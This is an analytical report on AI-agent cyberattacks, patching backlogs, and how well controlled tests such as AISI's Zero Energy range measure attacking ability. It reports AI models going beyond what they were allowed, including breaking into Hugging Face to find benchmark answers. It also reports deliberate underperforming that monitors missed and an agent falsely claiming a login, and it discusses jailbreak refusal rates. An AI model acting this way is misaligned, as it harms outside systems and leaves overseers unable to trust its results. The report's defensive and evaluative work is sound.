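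*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns that combined several kinds of system and used standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten of these campaigns between July and September. In each, the attackers got in through a vulnerable web application and then handed over to an AI agent. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, roughly one every ten seconds. The victims worked in fields including government, farming and education.

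### Success through volume

Most of these agents use ordinary scanners and known techniques, yet they succeed where ordinary scanners had not. *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, argues that their advantage comes after the scan. A scanner produces a long list of odd responses, most of which nobody had time to investigate. An agent can follow up each one, adjust its next attempt based on the result, and try any password it finds.

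Suppose one in 500 odd responses leads to a way in. A person who has time to check ten of them has a 2% chance of finding a way in, while an agent that checks 1,000 has an 86% chance, even if it is no better than the person at judging each lead.

This matters most for software that an organisation has written for itself. Attackers used to neglect it because an exploit for a popular product could work on thousands of victims, while one for Harrow's in-house ordering system would work only on Harrow. A company can install every patch its suppliers issue and still have old in-house applications that nobody has tested properly.

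Making more attempts helps an attacker only up to a point. An agent gains nothing by repeating the same wrong assumption, and some agents use a lot of computing power on false leads. A hardened organisation also gives them fewer leads to follow. The attempts also leave traces. TrustedSec describes an example from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) in which ARTEX caused hundreds of logged events while trying to run commands on one web server. A defender who was watching could have blocked it.

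### Whether attacks have increased

On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its staff named ARTEX as the main framework and listed five others, including Cairn. They had not seen attackers exploit any new weaknesses, and Martin quotes them as saying that the agents' tools "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold.

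The two statements are compatible. The rise may have begun only around the time of the first statement, since ARTEX had been available for just a couple of months by then. Also, one statement is about the total number of attacks and the other is about AI-assisted attacks. If criminals who used to work by hand switch to agents, AI-assisted attacks will increase even if the total stays the same.

Some of the increase could also come from better recognition. Once investigators know what traces ARTEX leaves, they will identify attacks they would previously have attributed to a person with a scanner. But Google, Microsoft, the FBI, Unit 42 and TrendAI all published cases or warnings about agent frameworks in October and November, so a real increase is a much more likely explanation. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers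 increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents. Nobody has published a reliable count, so the size of the increase is unknown.

Surveys are little help. In April, Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reported that 87% of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats. Five months later, Martin found no comparable rise in attacks. The respondents may have been thinking of phishing emails, but people who receive a well-written email usually cannot tell whether AI wrote it. Darktrace also sells protection against AI-driven threats.

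### Why the known cases may mislead

Investigators mostly learn about attackers who are noisy or careless. The attacker in the FortiGate case and the user of CyberStrikeAI both left their own servers open. A spy who avoids such mistakes may stay hidden for months, as many did before AI agents existed, and may never appear in any figures.

Known cases could greatly understate the share of AI-assisted intrusions that hit well-defended organisations. As an invented example, suppose that attackers using AI noisily break into 1,000 weakly defended organisations and quietly break into 100 well-defended ones. Investigators discover half of the noisy intrusions and recognise AI in half of those, which gives 250 known cases. They discover 5% of the quiet ones and recognise AI in a fifth of those, which gives one. Well-defended organisations would make up one in 11 of all victims but only one in 251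 of the known ones.

The missing cases could also be failed attacks. A well-defended company may not notice when agents attack it and fail, and it has little reason to publish anything if it does. Without a count of those failures, nobody can calculate how often AI attacks on good defences succeed.

Each investigator also sees only part of what happens. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not how they use other models. Irregular points out that attackers could split a campaign among several AI companies so that none of them sees enough to recognise it. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on an attacker's own machine. Security firms know most about their own customers. Unit 42's *Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the firm handled in 2025, all of which had become serious enough for the victim's security team to call for help. It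 leaves out intrusions that victims stopped themselves or never noticed.

The firms also sell protection, and a frightening report is good advertising. This gives them more reason to publicise an intrusion that took ten hours than an agent that failed after a week of trying, though it does not make their reports false. Anthropic used its report to argue that Claude's abilities are crucial for defence.

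It is hard to prove that an attacker used AI. The evidence in these cases ranges from Anthropic's own records, which are very good, to comments in code and an extortionist's claims. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a quote by John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst. If he is right, readers will soon learn almost nothing from the label "AI-assisted", and the important question will be how much of the attack the AI carried out alone.

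Finally, attackers generally use the easiest method that works. A criminal who can log in with a default password has no reason to use a valuable zero-day and risk defenders discovering it. As with the accidental break-ins by models under test, the old flaws used in these cases are therefore weak evidence of how far the attackers could have gone if they had needed to.

### What each view can claim

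People who think AI can now break into hardened targets can cite the AI-developed zero-day and the technology companies and government agencies in Anthropic's case. But no published case shows a criminal's or spy's AI agent taking over a hardened, actively defended network without human direction, so for that they have to rely on tests and the Hugging Face accident. The lack of such a case is only weak evidence against them, because most of these attacks happened before GPT-6 Astra came out, and its public version has safeguards.

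The view that AI multiplies ordinary attacks has the best support. It fits the firewall attacks, the operations against Japan and the NCSC's observations, and TrustedSec explains why old weaknesses have become more dangerous. But this evidence doesn't show that organisations with good basic security are safe, because these attackers could mostly find easier victims.

Sanabria's doubts about zero-days have held up fairly well. In September he had seen little sign that attackers were routinely using AI to produce them, and one probable example in May does not show that they now are. His doubts about whether criminals would find the newer abilities useful look weaker. While he was writing, agents running on models well behind the best were already carrying out large parts of real intrusions in the campaigns that Unit 42 later described.

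The patched systems that frustrated the firewall attacker and Google's disruption of the planned mass attack are not strong evidence that defenders will gain as much from AI as attackers. Ordinary patching explains the first, and Google credits the second to its own "proactive counter discovery" without saying that AI made the discovery. Incident reports also tend to miss defenders' successes with AI. If Harrow had used an agent to find and remove the backup password in August, for example, there would have been no incident to report.

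## Can well-defended organisations keep up with faster discovery?

If Harrow Pumps finds a password in a script, it can change the password that afternoon. A flaw in software Harrow bought takes longer to fix, because the maker has to write a fix and Harrow then has to install it before an attacker uses the flaw. A network that was hardened in October may not be hardened in December if its staff have fallen behind on installing fixes, and AI is greatly increasing the number of fixes they have to install.

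### From discovery to installation

Someone discovers a software flaw and tells the maker, who writes a fix, tests it and publishes it, usually with a short notice about what was wrong. Each customer then has to find out about the fix, check that it won't break anything and install it on every affected machine. Attackers can start exploiting the flaw at any point in this process, including before the maker knows about it.

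Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can see where the fault was. With open-source software, the corrected code is sometimes public before users can install it, as in Lee's Firefox experiment. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, argues that agents make published notices more useful to attackers, so company boards should monitor how long patching takes.

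Faster discovery by defenders therefore helps customers who patch quickly more than those who patch slowly. Suppose Google's agents find a flaw that no attacker would have found for years. Customers who install the fix that day are slightly safer, but those who take two months are worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. If attackers were already using the flaw, everyone needs the fix, but publishing it can still attract more attackers. This apparently happened with the SAP flaw, which six more groups exploited after the patch.

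### Many more fixes, but no more exploited flaws

Microsoft's monthly update on 10 November fixed 1,093 flaws, and October's fixed more than 1,400. A year earlier, the company averaged about 100 a month, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. Martin quotes Horne as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, which many of the world's servers use, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October.

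The Linux figure sounds worse than it is because any fix for a weakness that could affect security can get its own entry in the public catalogue, as SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains. Many entries may therefore be of little use to an attacker. The increase is still too large to dismiss. The Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) describes a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions. In the chart, each release up to version 6.19 fixed about 500 catalogued flaws, while version 7.2 fixed more than 1,500.

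So far, faster discovery does not seem to have led attackers to exploit more flaws. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws in Microsoft's products in 2026 up to 30 November, 4.7 times the 2025 figure. Microsoft had marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025, so the share of flaws marked as exploited fell from about 2% to 0.4%. These figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed, and criminals may need time to adopt tools that turn fixes into exploits. But British officials also said in November that they had not seen exploitation rise in line with discovery.

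Defenders can't easily tell in advance which flaws attackers will use. In Microsoft's November update, attackers were known to be exploiting only one flaw, which was in Outlook and had a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. Microsoft rated 63 other flaws critical, so a company that worked through the update in order of severity would have reached the Outlook flaw late. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* that a researcher had found the Outlook flaw using Claude.

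### How quickly attackers exploit flaws and organisations fix them

In 2018, attackers started exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch, according to Google figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was one day before the patch, and in 2025 it was an estimated seven days before. These averages can only include flaws that attackers did exploit, and a few zero-days that stayed hidden for months could lower them a lot, so they don't mean that a typical flaw is under attack a week before its patch. But attackers exploit some of the most dangerous flaws before a patch exists, and even instant patching would be too late to protect the first victims.

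Organisations are taking longer to fix flaws. The median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon data reported by CyberScoop. The data predate the recent surge in AI bug-hunting, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out, so AI bug-hunting did not cause the slowdown. The typical organisation already had about 50% more critical flaws to handle than the year before, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

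Qualys, a security company that supplied patching data to Verizon, gives a median of only nine days to patch flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. The difference makes sense if Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as patched only once the last machine is fixed. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median held steady over four years while the number of cases grew 7.7 times. However, 35% of cases were still open after 28 days, up from 27% a year earlier.

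Some organisations patched such flaws before they appeared on the list. This happened in 63.7 million cases in 2025, 30% more than in 2024, but the share of cases fixed this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi cites Verizon's suggestion that patching has a "speed of light", a limit on how fast it can go while people assess each flaw, approve the change and wait for a maintenance slot. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits if customers believe in this limit, but its figures do show that organisations are falling further behind even though they are patching more.

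Organisations can also try to pick out the few urgent flaws. In June, America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directed federal agencies to do this. The directive lets them defer lower-risk work, according to CISA (2026). Agencies get three days to patch a flaw in an internet-facing system if attackers are already exploiting it, can automate the attack and would gain some control of the system. At one agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws needed patching within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next routine update, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Agencies have until 7 December to adopt the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. It is too early to know how many will comply.

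For the most serious flaws, agencies must also check whether someone has already broken in, because installing a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Mandiant describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that spies install on network devices. It can survive restarts and ordinary repairs. Intruders using it have stayed for nearly 400 days, much longer than the 90 days that many companies keep their logs.

### Calculating the exposure

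If attackers have a working exploit for a flaw *E* days after its fix is published, and the organisation installs the fix *I* days after publication, the flaw is open to attack for *I − E* days, or not at all if the organisation installs the fix before attackers have the exploit.

The following numbers are illustrative. Harrow takes 20 days to install a fix, so an exploit that arrives on day 1 leaves it exposed for 19 days, and one that arrives on day 30 is too late to matter. Ten flaws a month with day-1 exploits add up to 190 flaw-days of exposure, or about six usable flaws open at any moment. In the table, all ten flaws are in internet-facing systems unless otherwise noted.

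| Situation | Flaw-days a month open to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Ten flaws, exploits on day 30 | 0 |
| Ten flaws, exploits on day 1 | 190 |
| Fifty flaws, exploits on day 1 | 950 |
| Ten flaws, exploits on day 1, fixes installed in 5 days | 40 |
| Ten flaws, exploits on day 1, eight of them in systems taken off the internet | 38 |

Taking eight systems off the internet helps Harrow about as much as patching four times faster. An intruder who got in some other way could still use the flaws in those eight, which total 152 flaw-days. Segmentation would reduce the flaw-days within immediate reach to 38 if the intruder's first machine could connect to only two of the eight systems.

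Flaws that are useless from outside can still matter a lot to an intruder who already has access. Koch's example is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that attackers were exploiting this spring. It gives full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account there, though it cannot get anyone in over the internet.

Limiting which systems outsiders can reach also helps against zero-days, because it blocks their attacks whether or not anyone knows about the flaws. Faster patching helps only once a fix exists. If attackers start seven days before the fix is released, a company that takes 20 days to install it is exposed for 27 days, and one that installs it immediately is still exposed for seven.

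The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that someone writes an exploit for every flaw. If attackers exploit only one flaw in a hundred and Harrow can tell which, patching that one in three days cuts its exposure from 19 days to two, and the other 99 can wait. CISA's approach relies on attackers exploiting only a few flaws and defenders knowing which ones. It would fail if AI let attackers exploit most flaws within a day of a fix's release, because nearly every patch would then be urgent.

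### Who can use AI more freely?

David Chismon's argument that AI favours attackers, at least for now, is mainly about installing patches. Attackers can reduce *E* by letting an agent try exploits until one works. Defenders can't reduce *I* in the same way, because a bad patch might disconnect everyone who works from home. Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". Martin reports Chismon as adding that some board members would see little difference between an attack that stops the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

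The right amount of caution depends on the flaw. Suppose that one untested patch in 200 breaks something at Harrow, at a cost of £20,000, so that skipping the tests costs an average of £100 per patch. If a break-in would cost £2 million, skipping them is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 20,000. It lowers the chance by far more than that when criminals are already using the flaw against gateways like Harrow's. For most of Microsoft's 5,552 flaws it probably doesn't lower the chance enough, so Chismon's caution suits the average patch much better than the few urgent ones.

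The case for defenders is that they see the source code first, can test it as much as they like, and can fix a flaw for everyone at once. A company that keeps its code private and runs its own online service has all three advantages. It can search new code before release, when a false alarm breaks nothing. It also gets much of the clear feedback that Chismon says defenders lack, because after a fix it can check on a copy whether the exploit still works and the software still does its job. Once the company updates its own servers, customers don't need to install anything.

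The advantage is smaller for other kinds of software. Attackers can read open-source code as soon as it is public, and the volunteers who maintain it had fixed only one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic's programme reported to them. The Center for Internet Security says that reports are multiplying while the capacity to fix flaws stagnates, and that the backlog has forced bug-reporting programmes, including curl's, to close.

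When customers install software themselves, fixes reach them at different times. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI finds flaws so quickly, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). That shortens the wait for a fix, but customers still have to install it. Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, thinks reviewing each Linux flaw separately is becoming impractical. SC Media reports that he suggests, among other things, updating every machine weekly, though he admits this would be hard for large organisations with long testing procedures and contractual obligations.

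Defenders would gain more in the long run if they could run out of flaws to fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November that the worst of the flood of patches might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). His impression is tentative and covers only one project, and a stronger model might find flaws that today's models miss. New code also brings new flaws, and some experts cited by CSIS warn that AI introduces vulnerabilities in more than 10% of its coding work.

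Chismon accepts some automation. The NCSC has published a framework for judging the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Harrow could let software update the browsers on its laptops, where a mistake would be a nuisance but easy to undo. It should be much more careful about letting an agent rewrite its firewall rules, because AI defenders in one experiment cut off all 30 servers they were protecting.

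The NCSC is also building Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents, with £60 million for its first phase. Martin says that phase will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Blocking is the kind of live action that Chismon says still needs a person's judgement. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on making such actions safe.

### Old systems that nobody can patch

Some systems never get a fix, because the maker has stopped supporting them or the owner can't risk changing them. Their flaws stay open and accumulate. If an old server gains one usable flaw a month, it has 12 open after a year, and those 12 add 360 flaw-days of exposure every month (12 flaws × 30 days).

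Faster discovery can make this worse, because an old product often shares code with its replacement, and a fix for the new version may reveal a flaw in the old one that nobody will repair. Neither the defenders' advantages nor more freedom to use AI for patching helps here. Owners can isolate the system, monitor it or replace it.

In May, the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". It predicted a "forced correction" to deal with years of neglected upgrades, according to Computer Weekly, and warned that some old technology may no longer be viable, according to The Record. CSIS is particularly worried about the ageing control systems in water and electricity companies, and wants government and industry to pay for some of the repairs. A water company can't switch off its pumps until new controllers arrive, so it may depend on network segmentation for years. Segmentation worked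 well in tests against Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody has published a similar test against the Astra models.

### What the NCSC thinks still works

The NCSC's advice of 1 December, as summarised by KBY Technologies, starts with disconnecting systems that don't need to be on the internet. Many of the remaining systems should move behind a login service or a company VPN, an encrypted connection for staff. The NCSC wants organisations to patch the systems that are still directly exposed "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor them continuously for signs of a break-in.

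It also advises them to replace or remove internet-facing systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in. For the rest of the network, it recommends passkeys (login keys stored on a device, which an employee can't read out to a caller), tested backups, practice in responding to incidents, and removing unsupported software. Backups need their own protection because ransomware gangs now try to destroy them. Mandiant advises keeping them separate from the company's main directory of accounts.

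The NCSC says none of its advice is new. It puts reducing exposure ahead of repairing the rest of the network, which fits the calculation for Harrow. It also asks organisations whether they could isolate and recover an exposed system, so it evidently doesn't expect prevention to work every time. The agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards, but expects that such attacks would probably be detectable.

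This is the NCSC's judgement, informed by the real incidents it sees, rather than a test result. AISI's result doesn't show how an organisation that followed all the advice would have done, because Zero Energy had only some of the recommended defences and no response team.

Patching within hours will be hardest for smaller companies, which Koch notes often lack round-the-clock security staff. If a fix for Harrow's gateway came out on a Friday night, Harrow might have nobody at work to install it until Monday. Harrow could hire a firm to cover weekends, but reducing the number of systems that need urgent patches would probably be a cheaper first step.

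## What controlled tests can and cannot show

Suppose Harrow Pumps follows all of this advice, and its managers then read that GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network in 12 runs out of 12. They can't infer directly from this result how likely the model is to do the same to Harrow, because the test used only one network and its conditions differed from those of a real attack in about ten ways. Some differences made the attack easier and some made it harder.

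### Which way the differences point

Several of these conditions come from AISI's technical report, which Zorz summarises. AISI had to turn off some Windows protections, including one that keeps stored login secrets apart from the rest of the machine, because they didn't work well on simulated computers running inside other simulated computers. The network had only the patches available before September 2026. The models only had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password, whereas a thief at Harrow would still have to find the right designs and get them out.

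| Condition on Zero Energy | Measured success rate, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No internet access for manuals or tools | Too low |
| No person helping the agent, and one choice of agent framework and budget | Too low |
| Nothing learned from one run to the next | Too low |
| No response team to notice a noisy agent | Too high |
| A start inside the network, with more access than AISI intended | Too high |
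| Some Windows protections off | Too high |
| A narrow goal | Too high |
| Safeguards off | Too high for users of the public model |
| Patches from before September | Too high for companies that patch within hours |
| A small network with no cloud systems, real users or old clutter | Could be either |

The effect of the safeguards depends on who is attacking. OpenAI tested the public version of GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's set-up would be realistic for an attacker who had obtained a copy without safeguards.

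The lack of real users could have helped or hindered the models. Employees fall for tricks, and their everyday activity gives an intruder something to hide in, but they also notice odd activity on their accounts and call the help desk. The lack of cloud systems could also have helped or hindered the models. If an outside provider ran Harrow's logins, an intruder inside the network might have no local login server to take over, but a stolen login might work from anywhere. According to Zorz, AISI itself calls a network with no cloud systems "unusual today".

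The rows of the table don't carry equal weight, and some can't have affected the Astra models' score, so adding them up would be a mistake. Both Astra models won every completed run, so better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might have made their attacks faster or cheaper but could not have raised their success rate. Any correction to that rate has to be downwards, while any correction for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never won, has to be upwards.

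AISI's phrase "a floor, not a ceiling" fits the models' abilities, especially as AISI did not measure how much they could help a skilled person, but it does not fit the danger to a particular company. Conditions in Zero Energy were easier than at a real target, so the 100% result could be much lower against a real company, and the test does not show how much lower.

AISI could measure some of these effects separately by changing one condition at a time. It could correct the error that gave the models extra access and run GPT-6.2 Astra another 12 times, which would cost about $2,000 in computing, based on the median cost per run. If the model still succeeded every time, the error would hardly matter. Turning the Windows protections back on would take more work, because AISI would probably have to host the network differently.

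### Twelve runs on one network

Winning 12 runs out of 12 doesn't prove that a model would win every time. If its true success rate on Zero Energy is *p*, and the runs are independent, it wins all 12 with probability *p*¹². A model with a 50% success rate would do that about once in 4,000 tries, so 50% is not believable. A common convention is to rule out any rate that would give a result this good less than 5% of the time. The lowest rate that survives is the one for which *p*¹² = 0.05:

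*p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

AISI can therefore be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy, under the same conditions, is above about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, which won all 11 of its completed runs, the figure is 76%. It would drop to 66% if the run that AISI's infrastructure cut short counted as a failure. AISI had a good reason to leave that run out, but with so few runs, that decision changes the figure by ten percentage points. A model would need to win 59 runs in a row to show, with the same confidence, a success rate above 95%.

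All these figures apply only to Zero Energy, the one hardened network on which AISI tested the model. Harrow's managers need to know what share of hardened networks the model could take over. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all the hardened company networks in the world, the result would show only that the model could take over more than 5% of them (the same formula, with 1 in place of 12). But AISI built the network specially, so strictly speaking even the 5% doesn't follow.

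If a model took over every network in a random sample, the lower limit would rise with the number of networks:

| Networks tested, all taken over | Share of similar networks the model can take over (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 5% |
| 5 | More than 55% |
| 12 | More than 78% |
| 59 | More than 95% |

Twelve runs on one network would use about as much computing as one run on each of 12 networks, but Harrow would learn far more from the second experiment.

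This matters more because agents do much better on some networks than on others. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran their attacking agent on several ready-made training networks before they added any defenders. It captured all five flags on one network in 77 minutes, 52% of the flags on another with 15 machines, and 41% on a set of eight networks. Liu and colleagues found even larger differences with other models. The best agents took over nearly everything in some of their eight networks, but never got past the starting machine in others. Anyone who had seen results from only the easiest of these networks would have badly overestimated the agents.

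The networks also have to be independent of one another. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising test networks from the security firm SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the networks used in the institute's research on multi-step attacks. The firm also helped to build Zero Energy. A team that has built several networks probably has habits, such as a favourite way of arranging administrators' accounts, and a model that can exploit one habit might beat all the networks that share it. Twelve networks from one team could therefore be much weaker evidence than twelve from different teams.

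For a company like Harrow, uncertainty about whether anyone will interfere with an attack matters more than uncertainty about how well the agent can take over an undefended network, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a spy has a 20% chance of getting a foothold, the agent has a 78% chance of taking over the network if nobody interferes, there is a 30% chance that nobody does, and the agent then has an 80% chance of getting the right files out. Multiplying these gives the spy a 3.7% chance of success. If the agent were certain to take over the network when nobody interfered, the total would rise only to 4.8%. If Harrow had no response team, so that nobody ever interfered, it would rise to 12.5%. Running the same test more often would give a more precise estimate of the agent's chance of taking over an undefended network, but it would not measure how likely Harrow's team is to interfere.

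### What one success proves

A single success can prove that something is possible. The first of the 23 successful runs showed that an AI agent can take over a hardened network on its own, even when the builders have not planted a way in, provided that Zero Energy counts as hardened. Before these tests, a sceptic could still have denied this.

To say that an AI agent reliably breaks into hardened companies is to make a claim about the proportion it can break into. Supporting that claim requires tests on many companies, or at least on many networks that resemble theirs. Repeated success against one network shows great skill against that network. It gives companies with different networks reason to worry, but it doesn't show how often the agent would succeed against them.

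OpenAI's definition of "Critical" has two criteria. The criterion for zero-day exploits requires success in "many" hardened systems, so exploiting one browser would not be enough. The criterion for end-to-end attacks mentions "hardened targets" but gives no number or success rate. Zero Energy is good evidence for a claim worded that loosely, but a company deciding how much to spend on defence needs a success rate, which the rating doesn't supply.

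Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. If a model made one attempt on each of 12 randomly chosen networks and failed every time, its success rate on similar networks could still be as high as 22%. That rate would frighten someone defending a hospital, even though a newspaper might report the test as a complete failure for the model.

### Other ways a score can mislead

*Answers in the training data.* A model may have read about a flaw before the test. That probably explains part of the drop in GPT-6 Astra's ExploitBench score, from 100% to 39%, when OpenAI switched to newly published flaws. noze takes the 100% to mean that the old test can no longer measure the limit of the model's ability, not that there is no limit. Irregular points out that a model can exploit a known flaw through a mix of reasoning and recall, and that a test with real products changes over time, because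 a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time.

Zero Energy was new, so no model could have memorised a solution. Later models could, because they may train on what people write about how these models got in.

Models sometimes cheat in tests or take unintended shortcuts. In the most extreme known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a benchmark they were supposed to be solving. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also report agents that retrieved published solutions or went beyond the systems they were meant to attack.

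A shortcut is harder to define when the builders haven't planted a route. On Zero Energy, an error in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first taking over the machines at its edge. AISI had meant those machines to be an obstacle, so bypassing them was unfair by the test's standards. But companies make mistakes in their router settings too, and real attackers could exploit them. The error makes the result a worse measure of how well the models can attack the network AISI designed, though perhaps not much worse for real company networks.

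ARTEMIS reported a login on the university's network that never happened, and a test that relied on agents' own reports would have counted it as a success. Booz Allen says it scores models from network traffic and machines' logs, "not model claims". Liu and colleagues' software checked for a marker file on each captured machine and, for some web flaws, checked whether the attack could read a random value from the database. An agent got no credit for finding a similar flaw elsewhere. Zero Energy's goal is also easy to check, because AISI knows what the correct password data looks like.

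Even with good evidence for each success, testers have to decide which runs to count. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 network attacks from Claude Opus 4.7's success rate because the model refused to continue. This is sensible for measuring what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, but an attacker using the same model with the same safeguards would have had a lower success rate.

AISI's figure of 20 human hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, as are most of the human times behind its time horizons. If all the estimates were double the true times, the models' time horizons would also be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The trend would be wrong only if the estimates were less accurate for long tasks than for short ones, which is quite likely because few experts have been timed on a 12-hour hacking task.

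Timing human attackers on Zero Energy would also help people interpret it. If skilled attackers could reliably take it over in two days, it would be a fairly ordinary hardened network, but if most gave up after a month, the Astra models' results would be much more alarming than they already are.

A model can also hold back on a test. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Astra underperformed on safety-research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. Astra can't have held back much on a network it took over every time. But when a model fails a test, testers now have to consider that it might have been able to pass. No evidence suggests that holding back explains Sol's failures.

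*Dependence on developers.* AISI could not have run the Zero Energy test without OpenAI's help. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off, from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of median length would take almost eight days in sequence, so AISI must have run several at once. The short testing period also left little time to change the conditions and try again.

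A tester who depends on a company for access to its next model has a reason to avoid annoying that company. There is no sign that AISI softened anything, and it published its own set-up error along with the result. SpecterOps, which helped to build the network, also has a commercial tie to OpenAI. It announced on 5 November, five days before the test began, that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use Daybreak Red in its work for customers (SpecterOps, 2026). Nothing suggests that this affected the test, but it would be better if the people who build the hardest test networks had no business with the companies whose models attack them.

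The American government has started to encourage more outside testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes guidance that a group of agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published in October. The guidance is voluntary, so developers can still decide who tests their models and for how long.

### Tests that would settle more of the dispute

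AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately, which would distinguish the 20% in the spy example from the 78%. The outside start is harder to build realistically because many attackers get in by deceiving somebody. The range therefore needs employees who can be fooled about as often as real ones. Simulated employees may be far too gullible or too suspicious. Letting an AI agent practise on real people would require their consent, and asking for it would warn them.

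Adding a live response team would fill the biggest gap in controlled tests. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. The team should not know when the attack will happen, because analysts who expect one will investigate alerts they would normally ignore. The testers could choose a date at random within a three-month period, tell only two or three senior managers, and give them a way to stop the test. They should also record what the team does on days without an attack, because a team that routinely disconnects machines would stop most intruders but cause more disruption than any company would accept.

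People already run tests of this kind. CISA's red teams, which attack organisations to test their defences, tried to break into two operators of critical infrastructure and gained domain-level control in both, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the red team eventually got through there too.

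An AI agent that took over both of these organisations would have done no better than CISA's staff, so its success alone would not show that AI has made well-defended organisations less safe. A test of that claim would have to compare the agent with skilled people on the same networks, and measure cost as well as success. An agent that only equals a human team could still be a serious new threat if it costs $168 and anyone can run a thousand copies.

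Testers could score stealth by counting alerts. Irregular says it could add this to FrontierCyber by requiring a model to reach its goal without setting off particular alerts, and some of Liu and colleagues' networks already include a simulated defender who reacts to suspicious activity. Their agents repeatedly attacked decoy services and left warnings in the logs. But a lack of alerts may reflect poor sensors instead of a stealthy agent. Prinos and Brush cite research that found the detection rules of three security products covered only about 48 to 55% of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, so an agent could go undetected because it happened to use techniques that the rules don't cover. The fairest test would run the same attack against several products and keep a full record of the agent's actions, so that the testers know what each product missed.

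Testing on many independently built networks would do most to justify the word "reliably", but AISI has announced no plan to do so. It intends to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, which will provide more evidence about the models than about networks. The main obstacle to building more networks is labour. Zero Energy took five months, so 12 networks of the same quality would take one team five years.

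Computing would be a minor expense. Suppose the agent attacked each of the 12 networks from outside and from inside, with and without a response team, and made three attempts in each case. Those 144 runs would cost about $24,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. The 72 runs with a response team would keep analysts on duty for about 1,100 hours if they were as long as the median run, though failed runs might last much longer. A government could easily afford this, but the testers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as hardened, or they would argue about it once they saw the results.

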